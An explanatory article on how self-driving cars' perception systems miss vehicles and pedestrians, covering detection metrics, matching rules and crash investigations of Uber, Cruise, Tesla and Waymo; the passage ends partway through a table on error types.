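# Perception failures in self-driving cars: finding missed vehicles and pedestrians and learning from them

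## How a self-driving car detects vehicles and pedestrians, and what counts as a miss

A self-driving car must locate the vehicles and pedestrians around it before it can steer or brake for them. Its perception system is the software that does this from sensor data. The central part of that system is the detector, a neural network that outputs a box, a class (car, pedestrian, cyclist) and a confidence score for each object it finds. Detectors sometimes output a box where there is no real object, which is called a false positive or false alarm. A miss, or false negative, is a real vehicle or pedestrian for which the detector outputs no matching box.

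Engineers study misses to explain crashes, to estimate how often a detector fails, and to collect examples for retraining it. This is difficult because a detector gives no sign when it misses a pedestrian. It also depends on terms that need careful definition, starting with "matching".

### From sensor data to a braking decision

Self-driving cars detect vehicles and pedestrians with cameras, LiDAR and radar. Cameras record a pedestrian's outline and colour, which help a network tell a person from a post. Locating the person in three dimensions from images alone is harder, according to *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a widely used public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. LiDAR measures distance with laser pulses and locates points precisely, but the points are sparse, carry little information about what the object is, and typically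 reach only 50 to 150 metres. Radar reaches 200 to 300 metres and measures speed directly, but its returns are even sparser. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi operator Waymo, describes the same roles for the three sensors and adds that radar still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view.

The next step turns these data into boxes. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), the Waymo Open Dataset paper, describes a simple LiDAR detector. It sorts the points into a grid of cells 0.33 metres wide, seen from above, and runs an image-processing network over the grid. The detector represents the pedestrian as seven numbers (three for the centre of her box, three for its size and one for its heading) and a score. Systems with several sensors have to combine their information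 at some stage. In an example from *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022), a LiDAR detector and a camera detector each produce a list of obstacles, and a fusion module merges the lists.

A box in a single frame gives an object's position but not its history, so a tracker links boxes across successive frames into a track that identifies them as the same object. The tracker of Sun and colleagues first discards boxes that score below 0.2. It then estimates each existing track's current position, assuming constant velocity, and matches the track with a new box if the two overlap enough. Each match adds the box's score to the track's running score, and each frame without a match subtracts 0.3. The running score stays between 0 and 3, and a new track remains pending until its score is high enough. A track at the upper limit would take ten frames without a match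 to fall to zero, which is one second at the dataset's ten frames a second. The tracker can therefore keep track of a pedestrian through a short gap in detection, but not a pedestrian the detector never found.

A prediction component uses the track to estimate the pedestrian's path over the next few seconds, and a planner then chooses the car's own path and speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 12 metres per second (43 km/h) and the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) assumes a delay of 0.3 seconds between sensing and braking, during which the car travels 3.6 metres. Stopping in the remaining 26.4 metres takes a steady deceleration of 2.7 m/s². If the detector first finds the pedestrian ten frames later, with 18 metres to go, the car needs 5.0 m/s². *Failing to Learn*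 (Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car pulling out of a driveway, where detecting it ten frames late may be pointless because the collision may already have happened.

### Matching boxes to real objects

Counting misses requires ground truth, a list of the objects in the scene that is treated as correct and whose labels are usually made by people. An evaluation program then matches boxes to labels, and there are two common rules for doing this.

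One rule measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area or volume that two boxes share divided by the total they cover. Sun and colleagues require an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. The other rule uses the distance between the centres of the two boxes on the ground plane. The nuScenes benchmark applies it at four limits, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results.

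The same position error lowers IoU much more for a small object than for a large one. The detector of Sun and colleagues starts from a standard pedestrian box 0.9 metres long. If a predicted box has exactly the right size and heading but sits 0.3 metres too far forward, its IoU is 0.5, and at 0.9 metres it is zero. A standard car box, 4.73 metres long, can be off by about 0.8 metres along its length before its IoU falls below the stricter threshold of 0.7. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance partly for this reason and partly because they wanted to score detection separately from an object's size and orientation. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that sparse LiDAR data often cannot support an estimate of an object's exact extent.

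Under either rule each label takes at most one box. A second box on the same pedestrian counts as a false alarm.

### The score threshold, precision, recall and average precision

A detector typically produces many low-scoring boxes, and the developer sets a threshold below which the system ignores them. The table lists, from highest score to lowest, the twelve boxes a detector outputs for a hypothetical frame with ten real pedestrians. Each row gives the precision and recall for a threshold that keeps that box and all the boxes above it. Precision is the share of kept boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the pedestrians found.

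| Score | Real pedestrian? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 0.92 | yes | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| 0.81 | yes | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.74 | no (signpost) | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 0.66 | yes | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 0.58 | yes | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | no (bush) | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.37 | yes | 0.78 | 0.7 |
| 0.24 | no (second box on one person) | 0.70 | 0.7 |
| 0.15 | yes | 0.73 | 0.8 |
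| 0.11 | no (shadow) | 0.67 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system keeps seven boxes, of which six are correct and one is a false alarm. It has four misses. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduces the misses to two but raises the false alarms to four. The two pedestrians still missed have no box at any score, so the system would miss them at any threshold.

Suppose the box around a pedestrian in the lane scores 0.15. Whether she counts as a miss depends on the score threshold, and published thresholds differ. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) counts errors at a threshold of 0.3, which would make her a miss, while Kaul and colleagues use 0.1, which would not. The bicycle study considers recall the more critical measure for pedestrians and cyclists, because missing one is worse than producing a spurious box. That is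 an argument for a low threshold, but a car that brakes for every spurious box is not safe or usable either.

The same threshold also means different things for different detectors. Kaul and colleagues ran three research systems on nuScenes, all at a threshold of 0.1. For cars, the system with the highest recall (0.70) produced 36,239 false tracks, and the one with the lowest (0.60) produced 3,440. The gap in recall may shrink if each system runs at a threshold suited to it. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that a fair comparison would hold recall equal or sweep through all the thresholds.

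Average precision (AP) does such a sweep and condenses the result into one number between 0 and 1. In the version that Sun and colleagues use, apart from their scaling it to 100,

AP = ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

where p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. In words: for each level of recall, take the best precision available at that level or any higher one, and average over all levels, with zero for the levels the detector never reaches. In the example the first four tenths of recall contribute 1.00 each, the next two 0.86 each, then come 0.78 and 0.73, and the last two tenths contribute nothing. The sum, divided by ten, is 0.72.

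AP is useful for ranking detectors but rather poor for judging a car, because a car uses one confidence threshold, while AP combines results across all of them. An AP of 0.72 does not show whether the car detected a pedestrian in its lane when it needed to. Benchmarks also compute AP differently. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues remove the parts of the precision-recall curve where either value is below 10%, so AP scores from nuScenes and the Waymo dataset are not directly comparable.

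### How conventions change the count

A small difference in a box's position can decide whether an object counts as detected or missed. Kaul and colleagues note that under a 2-metre rule, an object whose box is 2.1 metres off counts as a miss, even though a real planner could probably handle the error. The box also counts as a false alarm because it matches no object, so the same error is counted twice. Under nuScenes' 4-metre limit, the box would match the object and neither error would be counted. It is more worrying that a box 1.9 metres off counts as a detection under the 2-metre rule, because 1.9 metres sideways can be the difference between a pedestrian being on the pavement and being in the lane.

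The choice of matching rule can affect how detectors rank. When Caesar and colleagues scored published detectors by overlap, AP for pedestrians and bicycles was zero, so the detectors could not be ranked on those classes. When they scored by centre distance, a camera-only detector beat both LiDAR detectors on bicycles.

On nuScenes, a box must also have the same class as a label to match it, so a pedestrian detected as a bicycle counts as a missed pedestrian. Antonante and colleagues treat misdetection and misclassification as separate failure modes. The distinction matters for driving because a planner can still brake for a misclassified obstacle, although it may predict the wrong path for it.

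Some benchmarks don't count every object a detector misses. Sun and colleagues ignore labels that contain no LiDAR points, and nuScenes labels an object only if at least one LiDAR or radar point falls on it. Failing to detect a pedestrian whom those sensors didn't pick up therefore doesn't count as a miss on these benchmarks, even if a camera or a human driver could see her clearly.

The number of misses also depends on whether they are counted by frame or by track. Kaul and colleagues describe a detector that missed a vehicle directly ahead of the car for 38 frames in a row, which is 19 seconds at nuScenes' rate of two labelled frames a second. That is 38 misses by frame but one by track. A per-frame miss rate does not distinguish this case from 38 vehicles that each drop out for a single frame, even though a tracker could bridge most of those single-frame gaps.

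Caesar and colleagues added two measures of how long a system misses an object: the time from the start of a track until the system first detects the object, and the longest gap in detection during the track. They reason that many short breaks may be more acceptable than losing an object for several seconds. In their tests, a camera-based system broke its tracks most often, but its longest gaps were shorter than those of the other systems.

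### Why misses are harder to notice than false alarms

When the car detects an object that isn't there, it stops or swerves for no reason, and Ramanagopal and colleagues observe that test drivers can easily flag such events. A miss is harder to notice because it usually doesn't change how the car drives. The planner receives the same input for a lane with an undetected pedestrian as for an empty lane, so the car drives on. If the pedestrian is on the pavement or steps back before the car reaches them, nobody has a reason to look at the recording.

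Misses are harder to find in driving logs than false alarms. An engineer can find false alarms by checking each box the detector output against the sensor data, but finding misses requires searching every part of every frame where it output nothing. Kaul and colleagues show one error of each type: a phantom that persisted for 19 seconds about 20 metres ahead, and a real vehicle in the car's lane that no detection matched for about 16 seconds. They could identify the missed vehicle because they had human labels for the scene, which ordinary driving logs lack.

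### Networks trained end to end

Everything so far applies to systems in which a detector outputs boxes and a planner uses them. Developers have been moving towards large networks that learn the whole task, from sensor data to driving, in which boxes can be optional. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), who leads Tesla's AI team, describes a single network that takes in camera video, maps and navigation data and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. According to Elluswamy, the network can also output vehicle detections, traffic lights and road boundaries, which engineers use to debug it.

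Waymo's system identifies objects as an intermediate step. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component fuses camera, LiDAR and radar data into objects and "embeddings", learned lists of numbers that carry further information about the scene. Another component uses both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's trajectory. Training signals run back through the whole system, so it too is trained end to end. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, says that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, not an architecture. Keeping an object module also has a practical advantage, according to the article, because engineers who know what was in a scene can check whether the module found all of it.

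For Waymo's design, recall keeps roughly its old meaning, although an embedding might contain evidence of a pedestrian who is missing from the object list. In a network that produces boxes as a side output, the boxes are less closely tied to the driving. The network might brake for a pedestrian it never boxed, or box her correctly and fail to brake. Elluswamy calls the extra outputs reasoning traces that help produce the right action, which would make a missing box informative, but he supports this with examples, not a measurement of how often the boxes and the driving agree.

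Waymo also has a separate layer, which it calls independent, that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo doesn't explain in either of its two posts how this layer perceives the road, and according to the 2025 post, the main network supplies some of the signals for validation. If the layer relies on the same object list as the planner, both will miss any pedestrian who isn't on it.

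If a system doesn't output bounding boxes, an evaluator can only judge it by how the car drives. Elluswamy mentions a pedestrian walking a dog at night. Tesla's software passed her so closely that the driver intervened, and in a replay, newer software left more room. The replay is evidence that the driving improved, but it doesn't show whether the older network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and misjudged the gap, which would need different fixes.

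## Tracing a crash back to a perception error

A collision prompts people to examine a recording they would otherwise never look at. If the car hit a pedestrian, investigators know where she was at the moment of impact, so they can trace her movements back through the data and compare her real position with what the car's software recorded about her. Two US federal agencies do this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and determines their probable cause without assigning blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects across whole fleets and can require a manufacturer to hand over data.

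### Six explanations for a late reaction

When a car fails to brake in time and hits someone, the cause may be the detector, the tracker, the sensors or the scene. The table lists six explanations and the records that support each.

| Explanation | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Never detected | The raw sensor data contain the pedestrian, but no frame has a box or track at her position |
| Detected late | The first box comes well after she appears in the raw data |
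| Class kept changing | Boxes follow her throughout, but their class switches between frames |
| Track lost | Her track ends, or restarts under a new identity, while she is still in view |
| Sensor degraded without the system noticing | The images are washed out or the returns thin, and the log has no fault or alert |
| Hidden until too late | No sensor picks her up until shortly before impact, and the first box follows at once |

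Most of these depend on knowing when the pedestrian came into view. The car's own detections can't establish that time, so investigators work it out from the raw recordings, other cameras and the site. They need more than one source because footage can mislead. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that in a fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the forward camera's video showed the victim only from about two seconds before impact. Investigators who went to the street at the same hour found visibility considerably better than the video suggested.

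A log may also keep only the boxes above the score threshold, in which case a pedestrian whose box scored 0.15 looks the same as one who got no box. If the car stored the raw data, rerunning the same software version on it can recover the low-scoring box.

The tracker logs each object's identity, start and end times, class, speed and predicted path. Investigators can use these entries to tell a late detection from a lost track or a class that kept changing. The planner's entries show whether perception was at fault. If the log contains a correctly placed pedestrian, a predicted path across the car's lane and no brake command, the error was in planning.

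Fault logs are weaker evidence because they contain only the problems that the system detected. A log can be empty even if the camera was pointing into the sun, because the software may have kept running as normal.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, shows what an investigator might request in practice. For each crash, the agency asks for the software version, the number and type of visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, the event data recorder file, and the logs of the car's internal network. It also asks for video with and without annotations, a re-creation of what the driver's screen displayed, and a rendering of the planned path that includes the relevant road users. An investigator can compare the unannotated video with the re-created display and the planned path to check whether the software ever registered a vehicle that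 was visible to the cameras.

The explanations can overlap. "Never detected" describes the detector's output, while "sensor degraded" may be the reason for it, and an investigator needs both. Different explanations also call for different repairs. New training examples may help a detector that misses pedestrians in clear images, but they will not fix a tracker that discards good information. If a parked van hid the pedestrian, the only remedy may be to drive more slowly past parked vans.

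### Uber in Tempe: detected for 5.6 seconds, never as a pedestrian

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV controlled by Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had a roof-mounted LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras, and a human operator sat behind the wheel. At the NTSB's request, Uber played back the sensor and vehicle data, and investigators used it to build a timeline that remains unusually detailed for a public account of a perception failure.

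To predict movement, Uber's software first assigned each object a class: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The class usually came with a goal. For example, the system generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then predicted a path from the goal and the object's tracking history, meaning its earlier positions.

Two design choices mattered. The system stopped using an object's tracking history whenever the object's class changed. It also assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but if the system kept classifying them as pedestrians, it could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross.

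| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Class (sensor) | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (LiDAR) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (LiDAR) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (LiDAR) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other (LiDAR) | Switches between stationary and the left lane |
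| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | Stationary; not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (LiDAR) | Stationary; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | In the car's lane; fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (LiDAR) | In the car's lane; fully in its path |

Radar detected the woman when the car was roughly 110 metres away, a good distance at that speed. She was walking from the car's left towards its lane. Her successive positions showed that she was crossing, but each time the system changed its classification of her, it lost the earlier positions and so predicted that she would stay where she was.

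When the classification stayed the same for a moment, the prediction was wrong for a different reason. The system again had some tracking history, but it also applied the goal associated with "vehicle" or "bicycle", so it predicted that she would move along the left lane instead of across it. For more than four seconds, the software kept producing these two wrong predictions, both of which implied that the car didn't need to brake because she would not be in front of it.

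At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system used LiDAR data to locate an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around it on the right. The system treated the object as stationary, so the plan did not account for the pedestrian walking in that same direction. Three tenths of a second later, the plan was no longer possible.

The software then applied Uber's braking rules, which defined an emergency as any situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked the hazard or the operator took control. It did not alert the operator when that second began. Afterwards, the software braked if it could still avoid a collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car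 gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

According to the NTSB, Uber introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. When engineers don't trust the detections, they make the car slower to respond to real hazards as well as false alarms.

The car had the sensor data and the room to stop before reaching the woman, but it lacked a correct prediction. At 3.9 seconds before impact it was 74 metres from her, and stopping would have taken about 42 metres, even with the gradual build-up of braking that Uber's limits imposed. At 1.2 seconds it was a little over 20 metres away. Stopping from 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) at a steady 7 m/s² takes about 27 metres, so by then the system could not have stopped in time within its own limits.

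The car could also have avoided the collision by slowing down without stopping. Volvo had fitted the SUV with automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In simulations of 20 variants of the woman's movement, Volvo's system braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic.

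The system reported no sensor failure on the trip, but that alone is weak evidence that the sensors worked. A replay of the sensor data is better evidence. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran its September 2018 software on the data from the crash and reported that it classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. By then Uber had changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changed and had removed action suppression. Uber ran the test itself, and its engineers had known about this crash for months, so the result doesn't show much about how the new software would handle a different one. But it does support the diagnosis that the recorded data contained enough information to identify her.

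The system detected this pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. Under nuScenes' matching rule, which requires the right class, it missed her throughout, though she would count as detected if recall were measured by position alone.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. She looked down towards her phone from six seconds before impact until about one second before. The NTSB also listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Someone who sorted crashes by probable cause alone would file this one under driver distraction and miss the tracking rule.

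### Cruise in San Francisco: the car lost the person it had hit

In Tempe the error came before the impact, but a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then the self-driving unit of General Motors, made its most serious perception errors at the impact and after it. On 2 October 2023, a human driver's car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then started moving again with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Luu's notes on the investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

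Cruise had hired Quinn Emanuel to review the crash and the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical root cause. Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian before the other car struck her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.

According to Exponent's account, as Carrier Management (2024) reports it, the system then failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. Together these errors led the car to continue driving when it should have made an emergency stop.

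The right response to a collision depends on what the car has hit and where that person or object is now. Moving out of the way of traffic is sensible after a minor scrape, but disastrous if someone is under the car. The software had no person recorded at the woman's true location and placed the contact on the wrong part of the car, so it selected a response that fitted a different accident.

Of the failures in the table above, this is closest to a lost track, but an ordinary detector test probably wouldn't find it. Benchmarks such as nuScenes score boxes around road users in normal traffic. A detector could have excellent recall on those and still have no way to represent a person under the car. An investigator therefore has to continue the timeline past the first contact to the car's final stop.

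Outsiders can check much less of Exponent's analysis than of the Tempe timeline. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) points out that the public version is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Carrier Management describes a second-by-second account of the accident, but the redactions make it hard to judge how Exponent got from the log entries to the three errors.

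The first public description of the crash also depended on the company. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise later reported that the department's stated reasons included Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. An account that leaves out the dragging describes only a car that had a few moments to react to someone thrown in front of it, and omits the perception errors.

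### Tesla in glare, fog and dust: blind without a warning

As far as anyone has reported, the sensors were working in the Uber and Cruise crashes. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns cameras with impaired visibility and software that failed to detect the problem. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so a human driver has to supervise it and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a run-time monitor meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and alert the driver.

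NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By the time it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, the count had reached nine. In the one fatal crash, in November 2023, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

NHTSA's closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD also lost track of a lead vehicle in its path or never detected it.

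The phrase "lost track of or never detected" covers two explanations that an engineer would want to distinguish. If FSD tracked the vehicle and then lost it, the cameras were good enough for a while, and the log should show a track ending in the middle of the lane, which software can search for. If FSD never detected the vehicle, the log may resemble that of an empty road. NHTSA's summary does not include a breakdown between the two or the number of additional crashes.

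In either case, both of the driver's layers of protection failed for the same reason. Glare that hides a car from the detector may also keep the monitor from detecting a problem, particularly if both use the same images. A driver who sees no warning may then assume that the system can see the road. In its later letter to Tesla, NHTSA notes that the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system.

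Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system on 28 June 2024, one day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Even in those three, the effect could have been an earlier alert and not necessarily an avoided crash.

Some crashes may also have gone uncounted. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. According to a letter from Senator Markey's office, Tesla's automated reporting also receives no data when a crash is severe enough to disable the car's communication system, so the most serious crashes are among the easiest to miss.

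On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. A second NHTSA notice (2026) with the same title raises the estimated vehicle population from 2.4 million to 3.2 million and adds six recent incidents that may be related. Jalopnik calls an engineering analysis the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last stage before a recall, though a recall does not always follow.

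NHTSA next sent Tesla a letter, dated 2 July 2026, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as a 24-part demand. The agency asks for the crash records and the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it first appears, how long after that an alert follows, and which conditions the system cannot recognise at all. If Tesla has these figures, they would show whether the nine crashes were bad luck or the system was operating beyond its range.

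The letter also demands everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". The title has attracted a lot of attention, but the document is not public. In *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, the Romanian technology site Playtech rightly warns against treating the name as an admission that removing radar was a mistake, since it could refer to one narrow technical scenario. Playtech also reports that NHTSA asked Tesla to justify changing its "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removing the sound. This seems at least as relevant to the crashes as the document's title, because drivers can't respond to a warning they don't notice, even if the monitor works perfectly.

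Tesla originally had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including the one about "Radar Saves Us" and the request for logs and video of each crash. Those are the records that could show whether FSD lost track of a vehicle or never detected it.

### Waymo in Santa Monica: a child who came into view late

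A crash can also happen when the detector works correctly. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. In a statement that appears in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), Waymo says its technology "immediately detected the individual as soon as they began to emerge" from behind a stopped vehicle, and that the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

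The preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) broadly matches this. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one by its right rear door, on the side away from the robotaxi, went towards the front of that car and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. NTSB investigators used video from the robotaxi and a school surveillance camera. Their account doesn't give the time of the first detection or the speed at impact, so for now both figures come only from Waymo.

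If Waymo is right, this crash belongs in the last row of the table, and retraining the detector would have done little to prevent it. But a roof-mounted sensor might have picked up part of the girl earlier, as she left the car or walked between the vehicles, in which case the detection may not have come "as soon as they began to emerge." Comparing the raw recordings with the time of the detector's first box would show whether there was a delay.

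The remaining factor is the car's speed, and Waymo's own figures suggest that driving slightly slower would have prevented the collision. Under constant braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that began braking at the same point with the same force, but from below about 16 mph, would therefore have stopped before reaching her. The calculation is rough, since Waymo's speeds are approximate and real braking takes a moment to build up, but it shows why 17 mph deserves scrutiny even though it sounds slow.

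According to the NTSB, the crash happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone, so the car was well under the limit where it hit the girl. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is asking whether the car used appropriate caution in those surroundings, whether it kept to posted speed limits and how it behaved after the impact.

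Waymo responds that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph. "The same situation" probably includes the same approach speed. If so, the comparison measures reaction and braking, and can't settle the disputed question of whether a careful human would have been driving at 17 mph past a line of cars outside a school.

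NHTSA opened its evaluation, PE26001, on 28 January 2026. When the NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. The case is separate from NHTSA's query into Waymo's school-bus recall, which Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) covers.

### What crash records leave out

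Crashes are too few to measure how often a detector fails. NHTSA's Tesla file has nine in a population of millions of vehicles. If such crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, a count of nine is compatible with a long-run average of about 4 to 17 over the same period (a 95% interval). Even if an update cut the true rate by a third, the next count could still rise. Calculating a crash rate also requires mileage, and NHTSA has asked Tesla for its cars' monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024.

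Even an accurate crash rate would be a poor guide to the miss rate, because most misses don't lead to a crash. For a miss to cause a crash, the pedestrian has to be in the car's path, the detector has to fail for long enough, and the driver or operator, if there is one, has to fail as well. The vehicle in front of the car that one nuScenes detector missed for 19 seconds isn't in any crash file. Crashes therefore over-represent misses that coincided with high speed, poor visibility or an inattentive human, and collecting training examples only from crashes would give an engineer a small, unrepresentative sample.

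Uber's records show that a crash history can give little warning. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, the company logged 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car, and in two a passing pedestrian damaged it while it was stopped. The Uber car hit something in only the other two. In one, the operator had taken over and steered into a parked car to avoid oncoming traffic. In the other, the car hit a bent bollard that stuck out into its lane, possibly because of a perception error.

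Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times by then. None of those 37 entries indicates that the software discarded its record of a person's movements whenever it reclassified her. The ordinary driving logs may well have contained other tracked objects whose classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" on nights when the road ahead was clear.

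## Measuring miss rates on labelled data

Crash records leave out most misses, so engineers use labelled data to measure how often a detector misses objects. The miss rate is the share of labelled objects that match none of the detector's boxes, which equals one minus recall.

### Splitting the average into slices

A single miss rate for a whole dataset mostly reflects its most common objects. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five camera detectors on clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large US driving dataset. On similar images, their most accurate detector, YOLO11m, found 76% of cars but only 55% of people. Because the test set contains 39,711 cars and 4,242 people, the miss rate pooled across its four classes is 27%, close to the 24% for cars and well below the 45% for people.

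Engineers calculate the miss rate separately for slices, which are subsets of the labels that share a condition. The usual conditions are distance, occlusion (how much of the object is hidden), light, weather, object size and type of road user.

The boundaries between slices should reflect how the car drives. For distance, a natural boundary is the car's stopping distance. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, calculate it in metres as

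sr/3.6 + s²/(250f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyre and road. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction, that is about 26 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (f = 0.25). A slice running from 0 to 50 metres would mix pedestrians whom the car must already have found with pedestrians it still has time to find.

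Miss rates for partly hidden pedestrians are also more informative when broken down by which body parts are hidden. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, using a dataset that labels which of 17 body points are visible on each person. Hiding the lower body, as parked cars along a street do, raised miss rates more than hiding the head or upper body. For one detector, ALFNet, a hidden left hip raised the miss rate by about 21 percentage points and a hidden nose by about 4. The detectors also did worse on people seen from the side, which is how a pedestrian crossing the road usually appears.

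The miss rate for each slice of the data needs a stated score threshold, because the rate changes with the threshold. In the same study, raising the threshold from 0.25 to 0.75 increased the share of all pedestrians missed from 34% to 61% for ALFNet and from 6% to 11% for Cascade R-CNN.

### Separating a miss from a badly placed box

Once slices have shown where a detector fails, classifying its errors by type shows how. TIDE (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used tool for this, designed to work on any detector's output file. It sorts errors by the overlap (IoU) between a predicted box and a labelled one, using thresholds of 0.5 and 0.1.

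| Error type | What the detector output |
|---|---|
| Classification | A box that overlaps a pedestrian by at least 0.5, with the wrong class |
| Localisation | A box of the right class that overlaps her by 0.1 to 0.5 |
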